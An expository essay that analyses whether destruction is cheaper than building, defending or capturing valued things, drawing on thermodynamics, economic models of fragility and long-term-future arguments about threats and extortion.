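# Whether destroying valued things is cheaper than building or defending them

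## What is being compared when destruction is called cheaper

People have long said that it is easier to destroy than to build. Edmund Burke used this idea against the revolutionaries in Paris in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), writing that pulling down old institutions takes no skill and that a mob in a frenzy can undo more in half an hour than careful people can build in a century. Taken literally, that is a time ratio of about 1.75 million to one. Writers on the very long-term future care whether the saying is true because it affects how vulnerable wealthy parties would be to extortion. If destroying things still takes few resources for a civilization with the best technology that physics permits, a small party could extort a large one by threatening to destroy what it values, and the large party's wealth might not help it much.

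Threats matter most to a hopeful argument about how groups with different values could share the future. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill, bases this hope on trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant and fairly ordinary utopia, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Threats could cancel these gains. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice commits to mistreating a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. If he agrees, the resources go to things he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he would probably prefer a world without Alice, unlike someone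 who had made a good trade with her. MacAskill's short summary of the essay lists threats as one of three big challenges to the hope of compromise.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that even if people spend only a small share of all resources on carrying out threats, most of the value of the future could be lost, provided that bads weigh more heavily than goods. Bads might weigh more because suffering simply counts for more than happiness, or because some bads are much cheaper to make than any good that would make up for them. They do not claim that bads are in fact cheaper, and they say they have not looked into threats in depth. Whether the old saying that destroying is cheaper than building supports the second possibility depends on which costs one compares.

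### Four comparisons and a library

The building cost, B, of anything somebody values is the resources needed to make it, or to remake it if it is lost. The attack cost, A, is what an attacker must spend to destroy it, given its defenses. The defense cost, D, is what the owner must spend to make an attack fail or keep the damage small. The loss, L, is how much worse off the victim is after a successful attack, by the victim's own values.

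For some things, L, the loss when a thing is destroyed, is close to B, the cost of building it. A farmer whose barn is destroyed must pay for a new one and go a season without a barn. But a hated statue may have cost a fortune and leave nobody worse off when it falls, and no amount of money can replace a dead friend. A, the attacker's cost, rises with every guard the owner hires, so a figure for A is meaningful only if we know what obstacles the attacker faces. In Burke's account, the mob met little resistance. His ratio compares the cost of wrecking with the cost of building, and leaves out what it would have cost to keep the mob away.

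With these quantities the saying splits into four separate claims:

- Destroying a thing costs less than building it (A is below B).
- Destroying it costs less than defending it (A is below D).
- Destroying it costs less than capturing it, that is, taking it in usable condition.
- Making something bad costs less than making an equally large good.

Some invented numbers, in days of labor or any other unit, help distinguish these. Suppose a town has a library of old manuscripts. Gathering the texts took a century and cost 900,000, and the hall around them cost another 100,000. One night watchman guards the place. An arsonist needs 100 to burn it down, mostly for oil and a bribe. A thief who wants the manuscripts in readable condition needs 5,000, because the job takes wagons, men and a long, quiet night. The librarian can photograph every page and leave a set of films in each of ten other towns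 for a total of 20.

For the texts, building costs 9,000 times as much as burning, and stealing costs fifty times as much. But burning costs five times as much as defending, because the librarian can spend 20 to make sure that a fire destroys only paper and the texts survive. Comparing the cost of burning only with the cost of building would wrongly suggest that the texts are almost impossible to protect.

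The films change the other prices too. An arsonist who wants the texts gone must now burn eleven sites, which costs 1,100 even if he knows where they all are. A spy who wants to read them can break into one film store for 50, so capturing the texts is now cheaper than destroying them. The hall is no safer. It still costs 100 to burn, and protecting it properly with guards, stone vaulting and a water tank would cost 3,000.

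Two more invented cases cover what the earlier ones leave out. In the first, a farmer spends 1 to set wet fence posts on a remote moor. A stranger could pull them up and carry them off for 2, or haul out enough fuel to burn them for 3. A watchman for the season would cost the farmer 50. In the second, a hut on a cliff cost 10 to build. An enemy could drag a gun up the path and smash the hut for 200, or send climbers to take it whole for 1,000. The owner can block the path to guns for 5.

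| Target | B | A | D | Cost of capture | Destroying is cheaper than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library texts, one copy | 900,000 | 100 | 20 | 5,000 | building, capturing |
| Library texts, films in ten towns | 900,000 | 1,100 | 20 (ten more sets) | 50 | building only |
| Library hall | 100,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 10,000 | building, defending, capturing |
| Fence posts on a moor | 1 | 3 | 50 | 2 | defending only |
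| Hut on a cliff | 10 | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | capturing only |

Attacking the fence posts is cheaper than defending them, but this hardly matters, because the farmer loses only 1 and puts up new ones. No one could extort much from him by threatening them. The comparison matters more for the hall, where 100 spent on oil puts 100,000 at risk. Even there, a librarian who can make the threat fail for 3,000 has little reason to concede more than that.

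### Making bad things

Nothing in the table is evidence for or against the fourth claim, because a fire only returns the town to having no library. Disvalue is worse than that, since it is something bad in itself, such as suffering, and not just the absence of something good. The matching question for the library is how much it would cost to harm readers as much as the library helps them. A forger might print false medical books that make as many people ill as the real ones made well. This could easily cost him the full 1,000,000 if he has to earn readers' trust from nothing, but perhaps only 10,000 if he can slip his books onto the library's shelves.

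Alice's threat is of this kind. She does not need to touch anything Bob owns, so the costs of attacking and defending his property do not determine how cheaply she can harm him. Suppose a loudspeaker across the valley from the hut on the cliff ruins the owner's nights at a cost of 1, while a pleasure of the same size would cost 50 to provide. The hut itself is as safe as before. Even if a thief could take the hut for 50, so that destroying it cost more than building, defending or capturing it, making bad things would still be cheap. Strong defenses may even work against the victim. Bob's walls do not protect Alice's animals, and to rescue them he would have to attack and get past her walls.

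In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) expects that computing hardware designed to produce as much pain as possible per unit of energy would be no more productive than hardware designed to do the same for pleasure. Whatever conscious access, memory or links to decision-making a pleasure requires, a pain requires too. He thinks human experience is a misleading guide to this comparison because it reflects an evolutionary bias that a designed mind need not inherit. A deadly injury deprives an animal of far more offspring than a single mating produces, so selection favored making the injury hurt more than the mating pleases. The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so one should expect painful states to be easier to reach. Shulman answered that evolution had linked pain to bodily damage and that an engineer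 would not have to keep that link.

Another commenter linked this to extortion. If powerful factions want to fill space with pleasure, their rivals could gain by credibly threatening to fill it with pain. Large amounts of pleasure would then tend to come with a risk of large amounts of pain.

Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison means anything yet. He gives the example of asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, when nobody has said what a unit of either would be. He also points out that Shulman compares only what the finished hardware yields. Even if the yields were equal, hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to create. Magnus Vinding, in a reply to Shulman for the Center for Reducing Suffering, questions whether any pleasure is as intense as the worst suffering. On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is right,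 some bads have no matching good, however many resources were used to produce one.

Shulman's symmetry is a reasonable starting point, but he offers it only as a default. Knutsson's complaint about units counts just as much against a confident claim that bads are cheaper. Threats partly avoid this problem, because only the victim's values matter to whether a threat works. We can call a bad and a good equal if the victim would be indifferent between having both and having neither. By this measure, the answer varies from victim to victim. For someone who would refuse any amount of bliss in exchange for an hour of torture, bads are cheaper no matter how efficient the hardware is.

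### Prices at the limit of technology

The library example uses prices from a world with cameras, watchmen and oil, but the argument about extortion concerns technological maturity, the state in which a civilization has developed every technology that physics allows and that matters. Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, describes it through "end-state technologies", which nobody can improve further, in domains such as computing power, data storage, speed of travel and precision manufacturing. He adds that a mature civilization may not have the best of everything at once, because the best possible performance in one domain may require giving up some performance in another.

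Today's prices may be a poor guide to that state, partly because a single invention can reverse a comparison. Before photography, the librarian would have needed scribes to copy the texts. If they charged 50,000 for one full copy, burning the texts for 100 would be far cheaper than defending them with a copy. Photography reverses this, even though the fire and oil are unchanged. Building costs can also change. If machines could put up a new hall from stored plans, B would fall toward the price of the stone and energy, and Burke's ratio would shrink. Weapons also improve, so these examples don't show which side gains on balance.

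A less obvious problem is that many things are cheap to destroy today only because hardly anyone tries. The library has one watchman because few people burn libraries and the police catch most of those who do. The attack cost, A, is therefore very low, but it is the cost when the owner expects peace. An owner who expected a determined attacker would have spent more on protection, which would have raised A.

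The limits that no invention removes should still apply at technological maturity. Light has a fixed speed, and accelerating or stopping a mass takes energy. People therefore tend to use energy, mass and distance to compare destruction with building or defense at technological maturity, and money to compare them in present-day conflict.

Beren (2025) compares destruction, capture and defense in a war between two galaxies, each home to a civilization that has invented everything it can. The post opens with a warning that its author is not a physicist. Beren concludes that an attacker would need far more mass and energy to destroy a well-prepared defender than the defender would need for protection. Invasion would take even more, because a projectile only has to hit something, while an invasion ship has to carry the fuel to slow down and arrive in working order. If Beren is right, destroying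 takes less than capturing and more than defending within the same war. The same order held for the library's texts before anyone had photographed them.

### What is under attack

Anyone who says that destruction is *generally* cheaper should also list the targets they mean, because the four costs vary with the kind of target.

An object, such as the library's hall, is in one place, so one successful attack destroys it. If its owner values the original for its history, a copy cannot replace it, so all the protection has to go to the original. A record is a pattern, and it survives as long as one readable copy does. Stealing a record also differs from stealing an object, because a spy can copy the films and leave the librarian with everything she had.

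Building cost is barely a meaningful measure for a population. New people may restore the numbers, but few victims would say that they make up for the dead, so L can be enormous even where B (the cost of raising another generation) is modest. People also move, hide and fight back. An attacker who kills a tenth of a population has not destroyed it but has still done something terrible, and being able to do that much may be enough to make a threat.

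Land is hard to destroy outright, though an attacker can make it unusable for a long time. Most of those who fight over territory want to have it afterwards, so the cost that matters to them is the cost of capturing it. A cheap way to poison the ground would not help them, but it might be very useful to an extortionist.

A civilization contains all of these, spread over many places, so it is unclear what destroying one would mean. Beren thinks an attacker would be extremely unlikely to wipe out a mature and prepared civilization completely, but might seriously cripple one that it caught by surprise. Those two outcomes would require very different resources from the attacker. A claim that civilizations are cheap to destroy could therefore be true only in the sense of crippling them, though the victim's loss might be vast in both cases.

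## The argument from entropy

The four costs vary greatly with the kind of target, but the argument from entropy is meant to establish a rule that holds for every kind. It is based on counting. There are far more ways for a thing to be broken than whole, so anyone who changes it carelessly will almost certainly break it.

Aristotle made this point about conduct in *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that people can fail in many ways but succeed in only one, so it is easy to miss a target and hard to hit it. He cited the Pythagoreans, who classed evil with the unlimited and good with the limited. He was explaining why virtue lies between two vices, and did not discuss the cost of an attack.

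In *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, the psychologist Steven Pinker uses physics to support the idea that destroying is easier than building. The second law states that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, and entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could have. Pinker writes that the arrangements we find useful are a "tiny sliver" of all those possible. Any disturbance, whether a random jiggle or a blow from outside, will therefore probably make a system less useful. A sand castle is gone by the next day because wind, waves, seagulls and children are far more likely to push its grains into one of the countless shapes that are not a castle. He also quotes the Texas politician Sam Rayburn, who said that any jackass can kick down a barn but only a carpenter can build one. Pinker discussed the subject again in "Entro, evo, info", a chapter of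 *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

Pinker's aim is to stop people from looking for a culprit behind every misfortune, and to persuade them that wealth needs explaining and poverty does not. He doesn't work out what an attacker would have to spend. To get a claim about cost from his remarks, we have to add a final step:

1. The arrangements of a thing's parts that anybody values are a tiny share of all possible arrangements.
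2. A change that nobody guides will almost certainly end in the larger share.
3. So wrecking a thing needs no guidance, while making it does.
4. So wrecking a thing is cheaper than making it.

Even if every step of the argument is sound, it shows only that the attack cost, A, is below the building cost, B. Its premises do not involve defending or capturing things, so they have no bearing on whether destroying is cheaper than either.

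### The price of sorting a deck

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy makes the counting exact:

S = k ln W

Here W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Because of the logarithm, doubling W adds the same small amount to the entropy S, however large W is.

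The 52 cards in a deck can be arranged in 52 × 51 × 50 × … × 1 orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. Suppose the owner values only one order, in which each suit runs from ace to king and the suits follow a fixed sequence. If somebody drops the deck and gathers the cards without looking, the chance of getting that order back is about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷. For this deck and this owner, the first two premises are clearly true.

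Sorting a 52-card deck means changing whatever order it is in to the one its owner wants. Each answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of orders the deck could be in, so about 226 answers, or bits, are enough to identify one order out of 8 × 10⁶⁷.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum for those 226 bits is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly the energy of one ultraviolet photon.

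*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) recounts how physicists came to see why a sorter has to erase information. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being at a trapdoor between two chambers of gas. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, it would make one chamber hotter than the other and so lower the entropy of the gas, apparently without doing any work. It took physicists more than a century to find the flaw, which is that the being has to record what it learns about the molecules, and clearing that record produces heat. A card sorter has the same problem. The deck could have been in any order before and is in one order afterwards, so the information about the old order must either stay in the sorter's memory or be erased. A sorter who handles many decks will eventually run out of memory and have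 to erase some of it.

Experiments support Landauer's minimum. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, stored one bit in the position of a microscopic particle that could rest in either of two energy wells. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released settled at Landauer's value. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes a similar test with a different kind of trap. A single erasure can by chance release less heat than the minimum, because the limit applies to the average.

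This minimum energy is negligible next to the rest of the energy used in sorting. Lifting a single card by ten centimeters takes about 0.002 joules, some three million billion times the minimum for ordering the whole deck. A vandal who throws the deck a meter into the air uses about 0.9 joules, which is also far above that minimum. In principle, though, randomizing a deck has no minimum energy requirement, and an ideal machine could even gain a little work from it. At the limit of physics, then, disordering the cards does take less energy than ordering them, but the difference is only about a billionth of a billionth of a joule.

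The minimum work also stays small for things much less likely than a sorted deck. Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, considers the bacterium *E. coli*, which contains about four million protein molecules. By his deliberately low estimate, assembling them from loose amino acids cuts the number of possible arrangements by a factor of one followed by a billion zeros. The minimum work grows only with the logarithm of that factor, so it comes to about 10⁻¹¹ joules.

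Bunn then deliberately overestimates the entropy reduction required for all life on Earth. He imagines taking every atom in living things from the air and putting it in its exact present quantum state. Even then, the entropy the Earth gains by absorbing sunlight offsets the whole reduction in less than a year.

The energy needed to create order cannot explain why life took about four billion years to reach its present state. Most of that time went into finding designs that work. Human building is similar. The town library's texts might fill 80 billion bits, and writing those bits into a memory takes a minimum of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, but gathering the texts took a century. The cost of a barn likewise covers the carpenter's training, his saws and his days of labor, and almost none of it goes to order itself. Pinker seems to accept this when he describes humans as the species that uses information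 to resist entropy.

Technology can cut all of these costs. If machines worked from stored plans, almost the only costs left would be materials, energy and time. So we can infer very little about a finished object's B from its entropy.

### Whose order counts

The first premise depends on what people value. An owner who only wants the red cards apart from the black ones will accept about one order in 250 trillion, which takes 48 bits to specify instead of the 226 needed for one exact order. A poker player wants a deck that nobody can predict, so almost any order suits her. Somebody would have to stack the deck to ruin it for her, which takes skill, and a careless shuffle would repair the damage.

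England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, similarly notes that nothing in the physics of a flask of atoms marks some of them as a living cell. The flask holds a definite number of bacteria only once an observer, such as a microbiologist, has decided which arrangements of atoms count as live cells.

Thermodynamic entropy is a poor measure of what people care about. Shuffling a sorted deck raises its entropy by 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin, while warming it by one degree raises it by roughly 0.4, about 10²⁰ times as much, yet the owner minds only the shuffle. *Can entropy be defined for, and the Second Law applied to living systems?* (2017) calls the identification of entropy with disorder "totally unfounded". That is too strong if it means that no kind of disorder can be counted, since the disorder of a shuffled deck can be, but it is a fair warning against treating every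 kind of disorder as a case of the second law.

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2012), in *Falling Into Place*, keeps the connection but makes it depend on the frame of reference. He thinks there are as many kinds of order as meaningful frames of reference, and that a process can increase disorder in one frame while creating order in another. For example, oxygen spreads from the lungs into the blood because mixed states are more probable than unmixed ones. This increases thermodynamic disorder, but it also keeps the animal alive. An organism has many such arrangements, in which unguided change helps keep it functioning.

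Tooby accepts that valuable things are easily damaged. He lists strokes, blows and scrambled DNA as random movements away from the narrow set of states that we value. Most of the things an extortionist might threaten, such as barns, bodies and texts, resemble the sorted deck more than the poker player's deck, so the first premise holds for them.

### From likelier to cheaper

The last step is the weakest, because the number of possible arrangements does not determine how hard it is to get from one to another. Castle shapes are a tiny share of the ways to arrange either granite or the sand in Pinker's example. A child can flatten the sand castle, but a castle carved from granite may stand for a thousand years because its parts hold together more strongly. If the rarity of the shape made a castle easy to destroy, both castles would be about equally easy to destroy.

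De Oliveira Junior and colleagues give a form of the second law that deals directly with work. Taking a system from one equilibrium state to another at a constant temperature requires, on average, at least as much work as the increase in its free energy:

W ≥ ΔF, where F = U − TS

Here W stands for work, not the number of arrangements, U is the energy inside the system, and S is its entropy. The argument from entropy includes S but omits U. Scattering a thing's parts raises S, which lowers the free energy F and so reduces the work needed to destroy the thing. But if the parts attract one another, pulling them apart also raises U, which may add far more work than the gain in entropy saves.

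Leaving out U also weakens the second premise. When a pond freezes on a cold night, its molecules have far fewer arrangements open to them than they had in liquid water. This happens without anyone guiding it, because the heat the pond gives off multiplies the arrangements open to the surrounding air by a larger factor than the pond's own arrangements shrink. Total entropy rises, as it must, even though the pond becomes more orderly. So the premise is reliable only if we also count the arrangements of the surroundings, and then it no longer implies that the valued object will fall apart.

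We can use free energy to sort targets roughly by how much energy an attacker must supply. Some targets store energy and release it when destroyed, leaving wreckage with less free energy. A match gives off about a thousand joules. A hectare of dry forest with a hundred tons of wood can release nearly two trillion joules, so the arsonist supplies about a billionth of the energy that does the damage.

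Similarly, a reservoir that holds a cubic kilometer of water behind a dam, at an average height of 50 meters above the valley, stores about 5 × 10¹⁴ joules, as much as a hundred thousand tons of TNT. An attacker still has to breach the wall, which may be very strong, but the escaping water then causes the rest of the damage. Destroying targets like these can take very little effort because sunlight and rain have stored energy in them, not because only a small share of arrangements count as a forest or a full reservoir. An owner who expects an attack can remove some of that energy by cutting firebreaks or lowering the water.

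Other things are bound structures, whose parts released energy when they came together. Separating the parts requires putting that energy back. Chemical forces bind granite, while gravity binds the Earth as a whole, with a binding energy we can calculate.

Imagine peeling the planet like an onion, from the outside in, and carrying each thin layer away to a great distance. Suppose the density ρ is the same everywhere. When the remaining ball has radius r, its mass is (4/3)πr³ρ, and the next layer, of thickness dr, has a mass of 4πr²ρ dr. Removing that layer takes an energy of G times the product of the two masses divided by r, where G is the gravitational constant. This simplifies to (16/3)π²Gρ²r⁴ dr. Adding up the layers from the center to the full radius R gives (16/15)π²Gρ²R⁵. In terms of the total mass M, this is

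E = 3GM²/5R

The result for the Earth is about 2.2 × 10³² joules. The true figure is nearer 2.5 × 10³², because the core is denser than the crust. The Sun gives off about that much energy in a week. Collecting it from the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which Bunn puts at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, would take about sixty million years.

The planet formed when rock and gas fell together under their own gravity and gave off this energy as heat, so nobody had to supply it. Forming the bare ball of rock therefore released energy, while dispersing it would take a vast amount. This is the reverse of what the argument from entropy would lead us to expect. Gravity also tends to clump matter together without anyone guiding it, so a planet does not naturally end up as a drifting cloud of rubble.

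### Builders who do not pay for their energy

Even where building takes a lot of energy, the builder may not have to produce it. Plants use sunlight that would otherwise just warm the ground, and a river mill uses water that would run downhill anyway. Tooby compares organisms to hydroelectric dams because they copy themselves using energy that is already dispersing. Pinker notes that creating order in one place always increases entropy elsewhere, as waste, but waste heat that escapes to space does the builder little harm. Attackers can also use energy they didn't produce, as the arsonist in the dry forest does, so this reply removes an apparent advantage of destruction but doesn't show that building has an advantage.

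Self-replication also reduces the labor needed. According to England, a colony of *E. coli* in good conditions doubles about every twenty minutes. Making a new cell releases about 220 kT of heat for each of the 1.6 billion bonds in its proteins, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules in total.

By this measure, killing the cell does not take much less energy than making it. Bunn gives its volume as 2 × 10⁻¹² cubic centimeters. If it consists mostly of water, heating it from body temperature to the boiling point takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, a third of the heat released in making it. That is an advantage of about three to one in energy, compared with 1.75 million to one in time for Burke's mob. A disinfectant might take less energy. But if the attacker misses one cell in a flask of broth, there could be a million again in under seven hours.

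England also tried to derive a link between how fast a thing replicates, how durable it is, and how much heat it must give off. His formula implies that more durable replicators must give off more heat to copy themselves at a given speed. A molecule of RNA, with a half-life of about four years, would have to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole to copy itself in an hour. DNA, which is far more stable, would have to release at least 16 to do the same. He concluded that *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat that physics allows.

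Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no general law connects the heat released in building something with the difficulty of breaking it. Such a law would have let owners make things more durable by releasing more heat. England's formula treats decay as growth run backwards, so that a cell turns back into exactly the food it came from. Kolchinsky extends the formula to populations of any size and finds that each new copy would then require infinite heat. No real replicator can therefore have both a steady rate of growth per head and a steady rate of decay per head back into its ingredients. Real cells break down by other routes, into waste, so growth and decay are separate processes with no universal relation between them.

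Kolchinsky is writing about replicators, but his reasoning suggests a more general doubt about using entropy to show that destroying things is cheaper than building them. Someone who kicks down a barn doesn't reverse the carpenter's steps by removing the nails and returning the planks to the sawmill, so we can't infer the cost of destroying the barn from the cost of building it. Either cost could be much larger than the other, and which is larger depends on the object and the method of attack.

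Replicating machines could also make it cheaper to take things apart. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) consider dismantling the planet Mercury to build solar collectors. The first collectors would power mining for material to build more, and the job would take about 31 years. Overcoming Mercury's gravity would still take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, but the machines would get that energy from sunlight, and their owners would only have to supply the first few machines and wait. At technological maturity, then, we can't assume that building gets cheaper while destroying bound structures stays expensive.

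### Breaking a thing without scattering it

Attackers usually want to deprive someone of what a planet is good for, which takes much less energy than scattering the planet. Boiling away all the oceans would take about 4 × 10²⁷ joules, less than a fifty-thousandth of the energy needed to scatter the Earth, and almost everyone would die long before the oceans were dry. Similarly, a person can destroy a barn without separating its atoms, by breaking enough posts for the roof to fall. Some goods stop working when a single part fails.

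The best reply on behalf of the argument from entropy is that binding energy determines how much energy it takes to disperse matter, but L, the victim's loss, usually depends on a function that only a narrow range of arrangements can perform. If an attacker can push a thing out of that range without breaking many bonds, A will be low.

But the reply changes the argument, because the attacker now needs to know which posts carry the roof. An attacker who doesn't know must hit the barn harder or in more places, and spend more. The third premise, that wrecking needs no guidance, is therefore true only of an attacker with force to spare. A low A would also follow from the way the barn is held up. A builder can change that by adding posts, even though a barn with twice as many posts is no more common among the possible arrangements of timber.

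The number of possible arrangements matters most when the knowledge of how to rebuild is lost. Suppose a composer arranged a deck of cards so that the order encoded her last melody, then died without telling anyone what it was. A visitor shuffles the deck. Restoring a known order takes at least 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Trying every possible order, even at the minimum energy for a single bit per attempt, would take about 2 × 10⁴⁷ joules, nearly two thousand times what the Sun will give off in ten billion years. Someone who tried them all would still have no way to recognize the right one.

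If a composer arranges a deck of cards and leaves no record of the order, shuffling the deck makes that order extremely hard to recover because so many arrangements are possible, and better technology hardly helps. With a list of the cards, restoring the order would be easy. Destroying is therefore much easier than restoring when something is both intricate and unrecorded, such as a manuscript that nobody has copied, a species that nobody has studied or a particular person's memories. For a standard barn, or anything else with a stored design, the difference can shrink to the ordinary materials, energy and time required, which may favor either building or destroying.

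The argument gives even less support to the claim that bads take fewer resources to make than equally large goods. Gwern's objection to Shulman, that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, is the same counting argument applied to pain. It may well show that a random change to an animal is more likely to kill it than to improve it. But death is the loss of something good, and a dead animal feels nothing. Intense suffering presumably needs a working nervous system or something equally intricate, and such systems are also a tiny share of the ways to arrange matter. Someone who wanted to mistreat a great many animals would have to breed them and keep them alive, which random changes to matter would not do.

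## Complex goods that fail when one part fails

A second argument that destroying is easier than building starts from how the parts of a thing depend on one another, which counting arrangements leaves out. Many valued things work only while all their parts work, so the builder has to get every part right but an attacker has to break only one.

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components. It broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather at the launch stopped the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, from working properly. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model around failures of this kind. He imagines a firm whose product needs n separate tasks. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that we should expect to remain after the worker has done it. A q of 0.95 could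 describe a cook who ruins one dish in twenty, or a cook whose every dish is 5 percent worse than it should be. Expected output is

E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × b

Here k is the firm's capital, the exponent α sets how much extra capital raises output, and b is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone worked perfectly.

Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, good work on one task can't make up for a disaster on another. Kremer considers an economy in which quality falls by half in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 percent even if everyone else works as well as before. The other workers then have less reason to train, because their skill is worth less when the rest of the product is bad. The damage therefore grows over time.

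Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef. He mentions that not every job is like this, since a second pilot can take over if the first one fails. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, divides the economy into jobs that fit Kremer's model and "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. So we can't tell whether a complex thing is fragile without knowing whether some of its parts can do the work of others.

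Links between firms can increase the loss. According to *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, firms spend about half their revenue on intermediate goods, which they buy from one another to make other things. At that share, a 10 percent fall in every firm's productivity lowers total output by nearly 20 percent, because each firm produces less from the same inputs and also gets less from its suppliers.

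### Random damage and aimed damage

The same multiplication gives the chance that a complex thing survives an accident. Suppose each part survives a storm with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and the thing needs all of them. With ten parts, it survives with probability 0.90. With 100 parts the probability is 0.37, and with 1,000 it is 0.00004. To give a thing with 1,000 parts a 90 percent chance, the builder would need parts that each fail only once in about 9,500 storms.

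Builders can make each part very reliable, which is why complicated machines exist. If each of 1,000 parts independently survives with probability 0.99999, all of them survive together with probability about 0.99. But this reliability doesn't protect against a saboteur, who deliberately breaks a part. The attack cost, A, is the cost of breaking one part, whether there are ten parts or 1,000.

Adding parts raises the building cost, B, but may lower the cost of attack, A, because the attacker can choose the weakest part. Suppose the cost of breaking each part is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. The cheapest of nine parts will cost about 10 to break on average, and the cheapest of 99 about 1.

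Defending the parts one by one is also inefficient. An owner with 100 equally vulnerable parts who spends 100 more on guards can give each part only 1 more. The attacker then needs to spend only 1 more to break any one part, so the exchange ratio (his added spending divided by the owner's) is 1 to 100. A single wall around all the parts avoids this problem, and a stock of spares may too.

However, this reasoning assumes that every part is essential, in which case an attacker can break any part and doesn't need to know the design. That knowledge matters when most parts are inessential. If k parts out of n are essential, someone who breaks parts in random order will break (n + 1)/(k + 1) of them, on average, by the time he hits an essential one. For a thing with 1,000 parts, that is 91 if ten are essential and about 500 if only one is. An attacker who knows the design breaks one part in either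 case. But the owner may know the design too, and can then put all the guards around the essential parts. This is easiest when few parts are essential, which is also when knowing the design saves the attacker the most work.

Repair may also be cheap. If each of the 1,000 parts costs 1 and an attack destroys one of them, restoring the whole costs 1 plus labor, not 1,000. A car with a broken fuel pump is useless, but its owner needs only a new pump. *Challenger* was different because the failure of the seals destroyed everything else. The loss, L, depends on whether the damage spreads and on what happens during the wait for repairs. A hospital that loses power for one night may lose patients, even if the repair takes only a new fuse.

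Owners who expect frequent damage can also choose simpler things. Kremer lets firms decide how many tasks their product should involve, assuming that more complex products are worth more per worker but that each extra task adds less than the last. The best number of tasks satisfies

−ln q = b′(n)/b(n)

The left side is the proportional loss from one more chance of a mistake, and the right side is the proportional gain from one more task. Kremer uses this to explain why rich countries make aircraft and poor ones make textiles, but it also applies to sabotage. Suppose b grows with the square root of n. When q is 0.99, the best product has about 50 tasks. If saboteurs lower q to 0.95, firms that keep making that product lose 87 percent of their output per worker, while firms that switch to a product with ten tasks lose 56 percent. A calculation that ignored this switching would overstate the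 damage.

### Hard to specify and easy to break

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in MacAskill's series *Better Futures*, argues that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best we could achieve. It suggests that a future's value might be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy and free clones would then fall far short of the best because it would lack diversity.

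In their toy model, a future's score is the product of N factors, each a random value between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but the expected value of their product is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, this is about 0.03, and half of all futures score below 0.01. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. They also list six factors to show the effect of one flaw: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Without the third factor, the product would be 0.71.

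The model concerns how hard it is to reach a good future, so it doesn't follow that an attacker could ruin the future by ruining any one factor. People use "fragile" to mean both hard to specify and easy to break, which are different properties.

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that "a single blow and all value shatters". The blow he means is an omission from the goals that guide the future. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. If such a mind shaped the future, it might replay a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing a phone number. If you get nine of the ten digits right, you don't reach someone who is 90 percent similar to your friend.

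Something can be hard to specify without being easy to destroy. Nobody is likely to guess a phone number, but like the library's filmed texts, it survives as long as one copy does. A soap bubble, by contrast, is easy both to make and to pop. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but powered flight is common because engineers aim for it. How much gunfire an aircraft can withstand is a separate question that depends on things like its armor and where its fuel lines run.

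Spoiling one factor of a future's value would usually take far more than breaking one part. To remove autonomy from a civilization, an attacker would have to take it from nearly everyone, everywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss "linear" views, on which each parcel of resources contributes value independently of the rest. They estimate that our descendants could reach 20 billion galaxies. If all of these were equally good, then on a linear view wrecking one would destroy one part in 20 billion of the total value, and an attacker would have to wreck half of them to destroy half the value. So even if value multiplies across factors, it may add up across places, and most attacks are local.

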